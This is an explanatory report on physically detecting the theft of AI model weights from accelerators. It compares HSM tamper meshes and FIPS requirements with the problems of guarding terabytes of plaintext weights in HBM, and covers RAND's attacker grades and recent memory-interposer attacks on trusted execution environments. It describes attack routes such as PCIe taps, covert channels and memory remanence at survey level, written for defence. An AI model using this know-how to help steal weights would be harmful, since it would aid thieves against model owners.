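# Physical sensing to detect the theft of AI model weights from accelerator hardware

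## Where model weights sit and how a thief could reach them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's design can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains that a thief who has the weights avoids the expense of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the design, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and hardware to run the model on. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Theft here means copying, so the owner keeps the original and may never learn of the loss.

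Companies protect weights mostly with software, such as passwords, access rules and logs. A thief who controls that software, or who works on the hardware beneath it, can keep the theft out of the logs. Physical sensing is meant to catch such a thief with instruments that register a cut conductor, a change in a cable's electrical properties, an altered radio echo inside a case, or the current and electromagnetic field of a working chip. Engineers distinguish tamper evidence, which leaves a visible trace of interference, from tamper detection, which senses interference as it happens, and tamper response, which reacts automatically, usually by erasing the secret.

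Most physical sensing for detecting theft was developed to protect cryptographic keys, which are a few dozen bytes stored inside a small sealed module. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and are held in the working memory of many machines at once.

### From the disk to the compute cores

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, might run on a server with eight NVIDIA H200s. Its weights would take up one terabyte. The H200 is an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation with its own memory. According to NVIDIA, each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can be read at 4.8 terabytes per second. This memory is stacked beside the processor in the same package. Two kinds of link lead out of the chip. PCIe, the standard connection between a server's main processor and its add-on devices, runs at 128 gigabytes per second. NVLink, NVIDIA's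 own connection between accelerators, runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model fits, with 125 gigabytes of weights on each chip and 16 left for work in progress. At the listed memory bandwidth, a chip can read its share of the weights in about 26 milliseconds. Sending that share out over PCIe would take about one second, or two if NVIDIA's figure combines traffic in both directions, which is unclear from the specification. With all eight links running in parallel, the entire model could leave the accelerators in the same one or two seconds, if the receiving end could accept it that fast.

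The weights start out on disk, where encryption is routine. RAND's most basic level of protection includes best-effort encryption of stored weights, and the next level adds a key management system and encrypted transport between machines. The weights are harder to protect when a server has to use them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes data in use as the gap left by disk and network encryption.

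At start-up, the server decrypts the weights into host memory, the main processor's ordinary memory, and sends them over PCIe to the accelerators, usually unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights then stay unchanged in HBM for as long as the service runs. The chip reads them on every pass but never writes to them.

Confidential computing closes part of the gap. It uses hardware isolation and encryption to keep data in use hidden from the machine's owner and the host's software. The main processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system never holds. To send data to an H100, the H200's predecessor, the virtual machine encrypts it again and places it in a shared staging area, from which the accelerator fetches it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, explains that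 designers included this step because they treat the PCIe link as open to snooping and tampering. Newer hardware can encrypt the link itself and skip the staging area, but only if the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them all support it.

An article in ACM Queue on the first confidential GPUs describes accelerator memory divided into protected and unprotected regions, so that the chip can use its HBM at full speed. Jain and colleagues stress that this protection controls who can read the memory but leaves the data in plaintext, because encrypting it would slow every access too much. Nobody disputes this for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, but the literature conflicts on Blackwell, the next generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell B100 encrypts its HBM, though at the time no cloud company offered that chip in confidential mode for testing.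 Jain and colleagues describe both generations as holding plaintext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) mentions encryption for the processor's memory, PCIe and NVLink, but says only that GPU memory is protected. Plaintext is the safer assumption. NVLink traffic between accelerators, which was unprotected on the H100, is encrypted on Blackwell.

In the compute cores the weights have to be plaintext, because the chip is multiplying with them.

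Confidential computing is also optional. According to Jain and colleagues, it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times, and most models in service run without it. NVIDIA describes it as a mode that the customer turns on in the H100. This mode disables the chip's performance counters because an attacker could use them as a side channel (a leak of information through a physical effect such as power draw, emissions or timing). As a result, defenders can't use the counters as telemetry (the readings a chip reports about itself through its own software).

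During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, every group of accelerators that answers requests needs a complete copy, so a thousand eight-chip servers would hold a thousand copies in HBM, on top of the files on disk. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route to theft, meaning backups, leftovers from training, and temporary copies that researchers forgot to delete. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to shrink. Sensors on a server would not detect the theft of a copy from a laptop.

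### Five routes to the weights

The most direct route is to open the hardware or carry it away. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where intruders incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Stolen disks are useless without the key if the owner encrypted them properly. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, although attackers have recovered data from memory chips by freezing them first. HBM is also awkward for a thief because it shares a package with the processor, so there is no memory module to unplug.

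A less conspicuous method is to leave the machine running and tap its wiring, for instance with an interposer, a device placed in a connection to read or alter the data passing through. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks without loss from PCIe traffic alone. Raw bytes are enough because standard software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches and reads them in a predictable order, which reveals the model's structure. Link encryption defeats this attack. The weights cross PCIe when the service loads them, so a thief who fits the tap later has to wait for the next restart.

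Electronics also emit electromagnetic signals that a thief can pick up. A probe close to the chip, in the near field, couples to it directly, while a receiver farther away, in the far field, receives only radiated waves. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to steal a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and such attacks yield data slowly. But a cryptographic key is small enough to leak, and a thief may be able to use it to decrypt the weights stored on disk.

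Weights can also be copied over ordinary links by a dishonest employee, a hacker with someone's password, or malicious software. Jain and colleagues describe three attacker positions, and two of them use such links, one from a neighbouring machine on the same network and the other from a neighbouring accelerator on the same fabric. They cite TunnelS, an attack that copied the contents of HBM out through idle PCIe capacity while the model kept answering requests. This route is easy to underrate because it is undramatic. RAND found that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 data breaches made public by American government bodies had some physical element, so the great majority had none.

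If ordinary links are closed or watched, malicious software may send information out through a covert channel, a hidden route used deliberately for that purpose. RAND's examples include ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker, radio signals from a disk cable, and a memory bus made to transmit on a Wi-Fi frequency. Capacity again limits the thief, since sending a terabyte at an assumed one megabit per second takes about 93 days.

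| Route | What the thief can get | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Opening or removing hardware | Disks, boards, and whatever memory still holds | An open case or broken seal, movement, lost power, a machine missing from the network |
| Probing wiring | Everything that crosses the tapped link, readable unless the link encrypts it | Entry into the case, then a small lasting change in the line's electrical behaviour |
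| Listening to emissions | Fragments, most usefully a key | With a close probe, entry and perhaps a slight disturbance of the field; with a distant receiver, nothing on the machine |
| Copying over ordinary links | The complete weights | No entry; extra memory reads and link traffic, with the power draw and emissions these cause, much like permitted work |
| Signalling through a covert channel | A slow stream of data | The signal itself, as sound, radio or another emission; no entry once the software is in place |

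Copying weights over ordinary links, the route that yields the most to a thief, does not disturb the case or wiring, so a lid switch or tamper mesh would not detect it. Any physical evidence would come from what the chips were doing at the time, but chips also read weights from memory constantly in normal operation.

### RAND's attacker grades and security levels

The number of these routes an owner must close depends on who is likely to try them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories. It also graded attackers from OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity") by the people, time, money and access behind an operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these grades, so a system at SL3, for example, should withstand OC3 attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,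 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel on protecting research ideas, reproduces the definitions and builds on them.

| Attacker grade | Scale of the operation | Typical attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely thwarts most opportunistic professional efforts |
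| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | SL4: likely thwarts most of their standard operations |
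| OC5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

RAND lists seven kinds of unauthorised physical access: direct access to a sensitive system, access to an organisation's devices elsewhere (such as a laptop in a hotel room), planting a rigged portable device for someone to plug in, evading locks and cameras, penetrating hardware built to resist attack, armed break-in, and military takeover. RAND thought penetrating such hardware was probably beyond all but large organisations that do this work at scale. It puts side-channel attacks, wiretaps and attacks on machines with no network connection in a separate category, non-trivial access to data or networks.

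The experts' feasibility scores were rough averages of opinions that varied widely on physical matters, particularly side-channel attacks. The experts also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, against whom costly physical sensing would matter most, than about what lower-grade attackers can do.

RAND's physical measures get stricter at each security level (SL). SL2 has guards and a visitors' log. SL3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices. At SL4 the owner bans devices near the weights, shields their storage against eavesdropping and the simplest emission attacks, adopts confidential computing, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 requires supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, and storage cut off from every outside network except where production use requires a connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could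 yet achieve SL5.

### The owner's problem and the verifier's problem

RAND wrote for an owner guarding its own weights against thieves and insiders, as did Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This preliminary draft comes from a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its design keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, with shielded racks and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. It also calls for tamper protection on compute cores and accelerator memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. Current products fall short of this, and the draft notes that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

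An owner of this sort has several advantages. It chooses the building and the sensors, and it can make reference recordings, which are sensor data from known, permitted work, to compare with later readings. The adversary is a stranger or a few members of a trusted staff.

A verifier, such as a regulator or a state checking another state's compliance with an agreement, has none of these advantages. It monitors an operator, the party that runs the hardware, but does not trust it. The operator may hold the weights lawfully. It controls the room, could interfere with the sensors, and can choose workloads that produce misleading readings. Telemetry from the operator's own software is weak evidence, so the verifier would like an independent measurement of the chips' power or emissions. It usually wants to know what kind of work the hardware is doing, for example whether it is training a model or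 only running one.

Most recent sensing experiments come from this second setting. Their measurements also apply to the owner's problem, since a chip draws the same current whoever is measuring it, but their success rates carry over less easily. This is because training and running a model are distinct activities, whereas a thief's copying may happen during ordinary service and add only a little to it.

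A developer that rents servers from a cloud company, the case Jain and colleagues have in mind, owns the weights and controls the software, while the cloud company owns the machines, the wiring and the building. The developer would need the cloud company's consent to install any sensor to detect theft, even though the cloud company might itself be a thief.

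## How tamper detection protects a sealed key

A developer that rents servers may have to treat the company that owns them as a possible thief. Designers of hardware security modules (HSMs) have worked on a similar problem for decades. An HSM is a small sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and erases them if someone opens it. Banks use HSMs to hold the master keys for checking customers' PINs. The designers assume that a thief may have the device on a workbench with no guard present, so the sensors and the erasure mechanism have to work from inside the device.

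IBM's secure coprocessors are the model case. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes the IBM 4758, a card that went on sale in August 1997. It had a 66 MHz processor, ordinary working memory, and a smaller battery-backed memory for secrets. In November 1998 the card earned the first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, then the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) describes that evaluation.

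The IBM team did not think tamper evidence was enough. Smith and Weingart feared that a skilled attacker could open a device, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The user who is supposed to inspect the device may also be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill to inspect it, but may not want to be liable if it misses something. The team therefore made the card hard to penetrate and added circuits that detect an attempt and erase the secrets.

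### From the mesh to the alarm

The main sensor is a mesh of fine conductive lines printed on flexible sheets. IBM wrapped several layers around the circuit, embedded the package in hard resin, and enclosed it in a grounded metal shield. A thin flexible cable exits between the folds, because a standard connector would have left a gap in the mesh.

A monitoring circuit measures the lines continuously. Cutting a line creates an open circuit, bridging two lines creates a short, and damaging a line changes its conductivity. Any of these sets off the alarm, as does an accidental connection between layers. The lines are non-metallic and resemble the resin in appearance and chemistry, so an attacker has trouble finding them, and removing the resin is likely to damage them.

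The spacing of the lines determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) compares two commercial modules. IBM's later 4765 had lines at most 0.3 millimetres apart on its most sensitive layer, in a layout that varied from device to device. The HP Atalla module had lines 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart, in a single loop that was the same in every device. It also had contacts that opened if someone pried its two covers apart.

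An attacker may try to stop the erasure from working without touching the mesh. Static memory, which holds the secrets, can keep its contents at low temperatures even after the circuit cuts its power. The IBM card has a temperature sensor that triggers erasure before the memory gets that cold. Ionising radiation can have the same effect on memory, so the card also has a radiation sensor. The card treats excessive supply voltage as an attack, and it generates its own clock signals so that an attacker can't make the processor misbehave by altering the external clock. The 4765 also has sensors that detect light inside the case.

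Tamper detection has to work when the card is unplugged, or a thief could switch it off first. One battery therefore powers both the alarm circuit and the memory that holds the secrets. The card generated its first secrets itself at the factory, so that they never existed outside it. From then on, it had to stay within its permitted storage temperatures, even in transit. Immler and colleagues report that makers usually ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. The 4765 had an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C. It lost its keys if its battery ran flat.

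The battery also limits the sensing. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) argues that a circuit designed to draw very little power cannot measure a mesh very sensitively. *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (Hackaday, 2026), a report on a new mesh monitor, notes that the usual resistance and capacitance measurements are hard to make both sensitive and reliable. A monitor must be sensitive because an attacker may damage the mesh very little, and reliable because a false alarm destroys the keys.

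Smith and Weingart thought some false alarms were inevitable, because the card must respond before it is clear whether an attack will succeed. Cold storage or a mishandled battery change could trigger one. They designed a way to revive a card that had erased itself, but nobody could reliably distinguish an untouched card from one that an attacker had opened and rebuilt. IBM's support team decided not to offer the procedure, so a customer could lose the card as well as its keys to a false alarm.

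### The race between the drill and the erasure

Once the drill breaks a line, the thief has to reach the circuit, make contact with the right part of the right chip, and read the key before the memory loses its contents.

By a rough estimate, a processor can overwrite a key far faster than a thief can drill through to the circuit board. In the enclosure that Immler and colleagues built, the outer surface of the cover was 7.4 millimetres above the board. A drill advancing at an assumed 1 millimetre per second would take about seven seconds to reach the board, and the thief would still have to attach a probe. A typical key is 32 bytes long. A 66 MHz processor that writes four bytes at a time could overwrite it in about a microsecond, even if each write took ten clock cycles.

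When IBM's card detects tampering, a circuit separate from the processor erases the key, because an attack might disable the processor. The circuit connects the power supply of the memory holding the key to ground and isolates the memory's data, address and control lines so that no current can reach it through them. The card also erases its working memory and stops operating.

Grounding the power supply clears the whole chip at once, so, unlike overwriting by a processor, it does not take longer with each extra byte. A small secret is still easier to protect because it fits in a little static memory, which a battery can power for long periods and which fits inside a box small enough to wrap completely.

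A small key can also protect a large amount of data. Smith and Weingart point out that the card can keep encrypted data in its flash memory, or on the host computer's disk, while only the key stays in the battery-backed memory. Erasing the key then makes all of that data unreadable. The same method could protect encrypted model weights on a disk.

Erasing the key does not protect data that the machine has already decrypted, because a thief can read it without the key. To erase that data, an H200 accelerator would have to overwrite its 141 gigabytes of memory, which would take at least 29 milliseconds, assuming it can write as fast as it reads. The accelerator would have to keep working throughout.

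### Keys made from the envelope

Researchers have proposed eliminating the battery by having the device calculate the key from the mesh instead of storing it inside the mesh. The mesh acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF), an object whose tiny manufacturing variations give each copy its own measurable values. Because the key depends on those values, damage to the mesh changes the key.

*B-TREPID* (2018) presented an envelope of this kind. Immler and colleagues followed it in 2019 with a cover made using ordinary flexible circuit-board manufacturing, which avoids relying on a single specialised supplier.

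The 2019 cover has two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross to form 256 sensing areas. Each area contains about 1,800 tiny overlaps. Small differences in etching and surface roughness change an area's capacitance (its ability to store charge) by a few tens of femtofarads, or quadrillionths of a farad. The circuit measures the difference in capacitance between neighbouring areas, which cancels most of the variation they share, and produces 128 values. It then sorts each value into one of 40 ranges. By the researchers' conservative measure, each value contributes 3.46 bits of unpredictability, or about 440 bits for the whole cover if the values are independent.

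At the factory, the device measures the cover's capacitances, derives a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data with that key, and discards the key but keeps some helper data. Each time it starts up, the device checks the electrodes for breaks and shorts, measures the capacitances again, and uses the helper data to correct small measurement errors and recreate the key. A thief can't extract the key while the power is off because the device doesn't contain it then.

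While the device is on, its memory holds both the key and the decrypted data, as in any other HSM. The cover must therefore keep monitoring itself, and the device must still erase its memory if there is an alarm. This design removes the need for a battery only for protecting the device while it is switched off.

The error correction has to tolerate ordinary noise but not damage. Between −20 and +60 °C, usually fewer than three to five of the 128 values were wrong, so a drill had to disturb clearly more than that to be detected. The researchers gathered statistics from 115 covers but ran the temperature tests on only three, using a single circuit board and without the protective resin of a finished product.

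They designed the cover to detect holes 0.3 millimetres or more in diameter. A hole of that size always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. One of 0.2 millimetres still cuts at least one electrode in one of the layers, while one of 0.1 millimetres may miss them all. The researchers drilled several covers and also tried to repair the damage, with these results:

| Hole | Repair | Values changed too much to give the original key | Unpredictability lost |
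|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | None | At least 23 of 128 | About 80 bits |
| 5 mm | Cut electrodes reconnected | 18 | About 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm | Cut electrodes reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

The last column gives the number of bits an attacker would have to guess, assuming he could read all the undamaged values perfectly. Eighty bits means about 10²⁴ possibilities, which the researchers considered too many to search. Twenty-eight bits, calculated from their figure of 3.46 bits per value, means only about 200 million, which a computer can search quickly. The researchers acknowledged that the small repaired hole left the attacker a feasible search, though they knew of no way to reach the circuit through such a small hole. They had also made the 5-millimetre attack easier than a real one by exposing the target chip beforehand and repairing the inner electrodes before fitting the cover.

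The device also measures the total capacitance of each area, and in all these tests that measurement changed enough to set off an alarm. The cover therefore depends on its alarm circuit again when an attacker makes a careful repair, because the damage alone does not destroy enough of the key. To get past both protections, an attacker would have to disable the alarm inside the chip without doing much more damage to the cover.

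X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but revealed nothing useful about the key. The researchers could not test an attack that patches one cover with pieces of another, because their laser could not cut the material. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 but did not claim the prototype would pass certification.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the American standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved it in 2019, and its requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. It has four security levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and Levels 3 and 4 require more active protection.

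At Level 3, a module with several chips needs a strong enclosure or a hard coating that an attacker cannot remove without a high risk of serious damage. If the module has a removable cover or a door, it must immediately erase any unprotected keys when either is opened. Ventilation holes are allowed, but their shape must prevent anyone from probing the inside undetected. The manufacturer must either fit sensors that respond to abnormal temperature and voltage, or show through testing that such conditions do not compromise the module.

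Level 4 requires an envelope around the whole module that detects cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving, and a circuit that then erases the keys immediately. Testing alone no longer satisfies the rule on temperature and voltage, so the module must have sensors for both. It must also resist attacks that deliberately cause faults.

Products certified under FIPS 140-2 are still in service. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list on 21 September 2026. Government agencies can keep these products in existing systems, but new systems need products certified under FIPS 140-3.

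A buyer may learn less about the mesh from a certificate than they expect. Immler and colleagues found that HP's Atalla module, with its 1-millimetre lines, had certificates at both Level 3 and Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. The two versions apparently differed only in how they responded to abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures. Immler and colleagues also point out that some other schemes don't require a device to withstand every attack. Evaluators score the effort that an attack takes, and the device passes if the total is high enough.

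### Lingering data and unprotected wires

Erasure can fail because memory doesn't always lose its contents when it loses power. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, summarise earlier research in which data survived for seconds or minutes at extreme temperatures or voltages. A value held in the same memory cell for a long time can also leave a lasting imprint. To counter this, IBM's card periodically inverts the stored bits. Overwriting the data is an alternative to cutting the power, but it needs a circuit that still works during the attack.

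Drimer and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of failure, in two payment terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought their terminals online for less than $20 each. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could qualify in several ways, such as by showing that defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours.

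Both terminals protected their cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, contacts under the keypad panel, and a sensor mesh to detect drilling from behind. Its processor was encased in resin inside another mesh. The Dione had fewer sensors, but its processor and keypad were sealed together in resin.

However, the connection between the customer's card and the terminal carried the card details and PIN unencrypted, and part of this connection ran outside the protected area. The researchers tapped it on both models with cheap, everyday materials and recorded enough to make a working copy of the card's magnetic strip. With practice, fitting the tap took minutes. For a BBC television programme, they repeated the attack on a terminal from a London shop without triggering its tamper detection.

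The sensors had mostly worked as designed, but the attack bypassed them. Drimer and colleagues blamed the way the manufacturers had combined physical protection with encryption and procedures. The bank's and merchant's keys were inside the protected area, while the customer's data passed outside it. An AI company could make the same mistake by sealing the key to its weights in an excellent HSM and then sending the decrypted weights across an unprotected link.

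### Conditions for success

The secret has to be small so that the device can retain it while unplugged and erase it when tampering is detected. The protected volume has to be small too, because a larger box needs more mesh, and each extra line can break, drift with temperature or pick up interference. Sensing for larger enclosures has to tolerate this extra noise and still detect a small hole.

The wrapping that protects a card from drilling also traps heat. Resin can conduct a modest amount of heat to the outside, and IBM's card had a slow processor by modern standards. Immler and colleagues left room for a heatsink under their cover. Equipment that needs fans or pipes must have openings for them, and an attacker could get in through any of these. A card that communicates through one thin cable has few openings to protect.

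Nobody can service the inside of a sealed module without triggering the erasure. Smith and Weingart accepted that their card could never be opened for examination, so they designed its software to be updated and repaired from outside. If a component fails, the whole module usually has to be replaced. That is acceptable for a small card that seldom fails, but much less so for equipment that technicians have to open regularly.

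Finally, the owner needs a backup of any key that it must not lose. The alarm can be quick to erase the key only if the owner can recover from the erasure. The owner can keep the backup in another HSM or divide it among several trusted people so that none of them can use the key alone. Each backup also needs protection, since a thief who can get the key from a backup doesn't need to break into the first module.

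## Why weights in memory cannot be guarded like a key

An owner who wanted HSM-level protection for the one-terabyte model described earlier would have to guard about 31 billion times as much data as a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long. With the model split across a server's eight H200s, each accelerator holds 125 gigabytes of weights, the size of nearly four billion keys.

| | 256-bit key in an HSM | One terabyte of weights on eight H200s |
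|---|---|---|
| Volume to protect | A card-sized box with one thin cable | A server with cooling, power feeds and fast network links |
| Copies in service | One, plus a few backups | One per server, so 1,000 in a fleet of 1,000 |
| Heat | Little enough to escape through resin | 5,600 watts, if each accelerator draws 700 |
| Exposure during use | The key stays inside and only results come out | The chips read every weight from HBM up to 38 times a second |
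| Erasure | About a microsecond, on battery power if necessary | At least 26 milliseconds, at full power with working accelerators |
| Value of a fragment | None until the thief has nearly all of it | Uncertain, since a damaged model may still run |
| After a theft | The owner issues a new key | The stolen copy works for as long as anyone wants the model |

The volume matters because a tamper mesh has to cover the whole surface. A module measuring 15 by 10 by 2 centimetres has a surface area of 0.04 square metres, and one layer of mesh with a line every 0.3 millimetres would need about 130 metres of line. A server might measure 45 by 80 by 35 centimetres, with 40 times the surface area, and one layer would need more than five kilometres of line. The owner would also have to get 5,600 watts of heat out through the mesh.

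Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that sealing what is effectively a full GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure is substantially harder than building an HSM, which contains fairly simple cryptographic chips. They also note that cryptographers spent decades showing that an HSM can use a key without revealing it, and that nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models. A model's answers carry some information about its weights, and a rival can train a new model on enough of those answers to imitate the original, however well the hardware is sealed.

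Stealing part of a model also differs from stealing part of a key. A thief who has 216 bits of a 256-bit key can find the other 40 by trying about a trillion possibilities, which is feasible. If he has only half the bits, the search is infeasible. He can't guess missing weights this way because there are far too many of them and he has no quick test for a right answer. But a model can tolerate small errors in its weights. Developers often store weights at reduced precision to save memory, and the model still works. How much a thief could do with half of a model's weights depends on the model and on which half he has.

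### Overwriting the memory

If an H200 can write to its HBM as fast as it reads, it can overwrite 125 gigabytes in 26 milliseconds, and eight chips working in parallel can erase the entire model in the same time. That is about 26,000 times longer than the microsecond estimated for erasing a key, but much shorter than the seven seconds a drill might need to get through an HSM's cover.

Overwriting HBM is difficult because a lot of equipment has to keep working during those 26 milliseconds. IBM's card erases its key with a simple circuit that cuts the power to a memory chip, without involving the processor. To overwrite HBM, the accelerator needs its memory controllers (the circuits that read and write the HBM), its clocks, and either software or built-in firmware to issue the writes. It must first receive the alarm and interrupt its current work. A thief can prevent the erasure by cutting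 the power or crashing the chip before the alarm goes off.

A reserve of power would help. At 700 watts, an accelerator uses about 18 joules in 26 milliseconds, and all eight use about 146. A button cell stores more energy than that but delivers it far too slowly. A bank of capacitors could deliver it in time, if the server's designers put it where the thief could not disconnect it first. The fans and pumps could safely stop for that long.

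A partial erasure can also help. After 13 milliseconds, half the weights are gone. Firmware could overwrite scattered parts of every layer first, so that the remainder would be less useful than an intact half of the model. The owner would have to test how much damage stops a given model from working.

A false alarm does less harm on an accelerator than in an HSM. When IBM's card erased itself by mistake, the customer lost the keys and the card. The weights in HBM are a copy of a file on disk, so the owner can load them again. Sending them over PCIe takes a second or two, though reading the disk and restarting the service take longer. The owner can therefore use a more sensitive sensor, within limits. If each server had one false alarm a year, a fleet of 1,000 would have nearly three a day, and each would interrupt some customers' requests.

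Erasure protects only the copy in that server. A thief who fails at one machine still has 999 others to try.

### What remains after the power goes off

Cutting the power would be simpler than overwriting, and it needs no working processor. HBM is dynamic memory, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to renew it many times a second, and it can't do this without power.

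The contents fade gradually, however. Manufacturers guarantee that a cell will hold its charge for only tens of milliseconds, but most cells hold it for much longer. Halderman and colleagues showed in 2008 that ordinary computer memory keeps its contents for seconds at room temperature and for minutes when chilled. Engineers call this remanence.

Those experiments used ordinary memory modules, and their timings can't be applied directly to HBM because retention depends on cell design and temperature. HBM runs hot in a busy server, which makes its charge leak faster. A thief who wants to chill the HBM has to deal with the accelerator's heatsink first, and can't unplug the HBM to read it in another machine.

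The thief might instead leave the accelerator in place, restore the power, and use the chip itself to read whatever remains in memory. Designers can block this by having the chip clear its memory at every start, before it accepts commands. An owner who relies on the data decaying after power is lost needs to know how long that takes on their accelerators at the lowest temperature a thief could cool them to.

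Partial decay does more harm to weights than to a key. Suppose that 1 percent of the bits are wrong by the time the thief reads them. A 256-bit key would then contain two or three errors, and a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 2.8 million ways to choose three wrong bits out of 256. In a model with one trillion eight-bit weights, about 77 billion weights, or 7.7 percent, would have at least one wrong bit. Some errors would barely change a weight, while others would change it drastically. Any error-correcting codes in the memory would repair some of the damage, and further training might repair more, but it requires hardware and skill.

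Encryption deals with remanence more reliably. If a processor encrypts its memory with a key kept inside the processor, losing power destroys the key and leaves the fading contents unreadable. AMD told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that SEV-SNP, its system for encrypting the memory of virtual machines, can mitigate "offline" attacks on memory, such as reading it after a shutdown. But SEV-SNP applies to the main processor's memory and doesn't protect weights stored in HBM as plaintext.

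### How far encryption reduces the problem to a key

An owner might argue that physical sensing is unnecessary if the weights are encrypted, because then only the key needs guarding, and HSMs already guard keys well.

The reply is correct for stored weights, however large the file. It is also correct for weights crossing PCIe or NVLink or held in the host's memory, if confidential computing encrypts them there and the devices at both ends keep their keys safe.

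Encryption does not protect the weights while the chip is using them, because an H100 or H200 keeps them in HBM as plaintext. Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. If it does, a thief could learn nothing useful from data that remains in the memory after the power is cut, or from probing the connections between the memory and the processor. The processor would still have to decrypt each weight before multiplying with it, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model.

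Encryption therefore shrinks the space that an owner has to protect physically. In an H100 server without confidential computing, the weights are exposed in the host's memory, on PCIe, on NVLink, in HBM and in the compute cores. In a Blackwell server with all its encryption features turned on, they may be exposed only inside the accelerator packages. Guarding eight packages is much easier than guarding a whole server, though each package still contains 125 gigabytes of weights and gives off hundreds of watts.

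The makers don't promise to protect those packages, or the server around them, from physical attack. Goodin reports that NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all exclude such attacks from the threat models of their confidential computing products, and promise only that the protection holds when an attacker controls the operating system. The H100's designers did treat PCIe as open to snooping, but encrypting that link does not guarantee the machine against physical attack.

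Customers could easily miss the exclusion. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed its product protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". He also found that the AI company Anthropic had written in a post that such systems include protections against physical attacks. More than a dozen other organisations had made similarly misleading statements.

### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed what the exclusion means in practice by publishing three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated regions in which a processor keeps code and data encrypted. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In each attack, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory.

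Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to Intel, the team could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven said the device cost less than 50 euros.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the encrypted traffic, but Intel acknowledges that both methods can expose SGX's attestation keys. A processor uses these keys to sign attestations, which are reports that identify its hardware and software to a remote customer. Someone who has one of these keys can sign false reports.

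Both attacks worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. In October, the group behind WireTap extended its work to the newer DDR5 with an attack called TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

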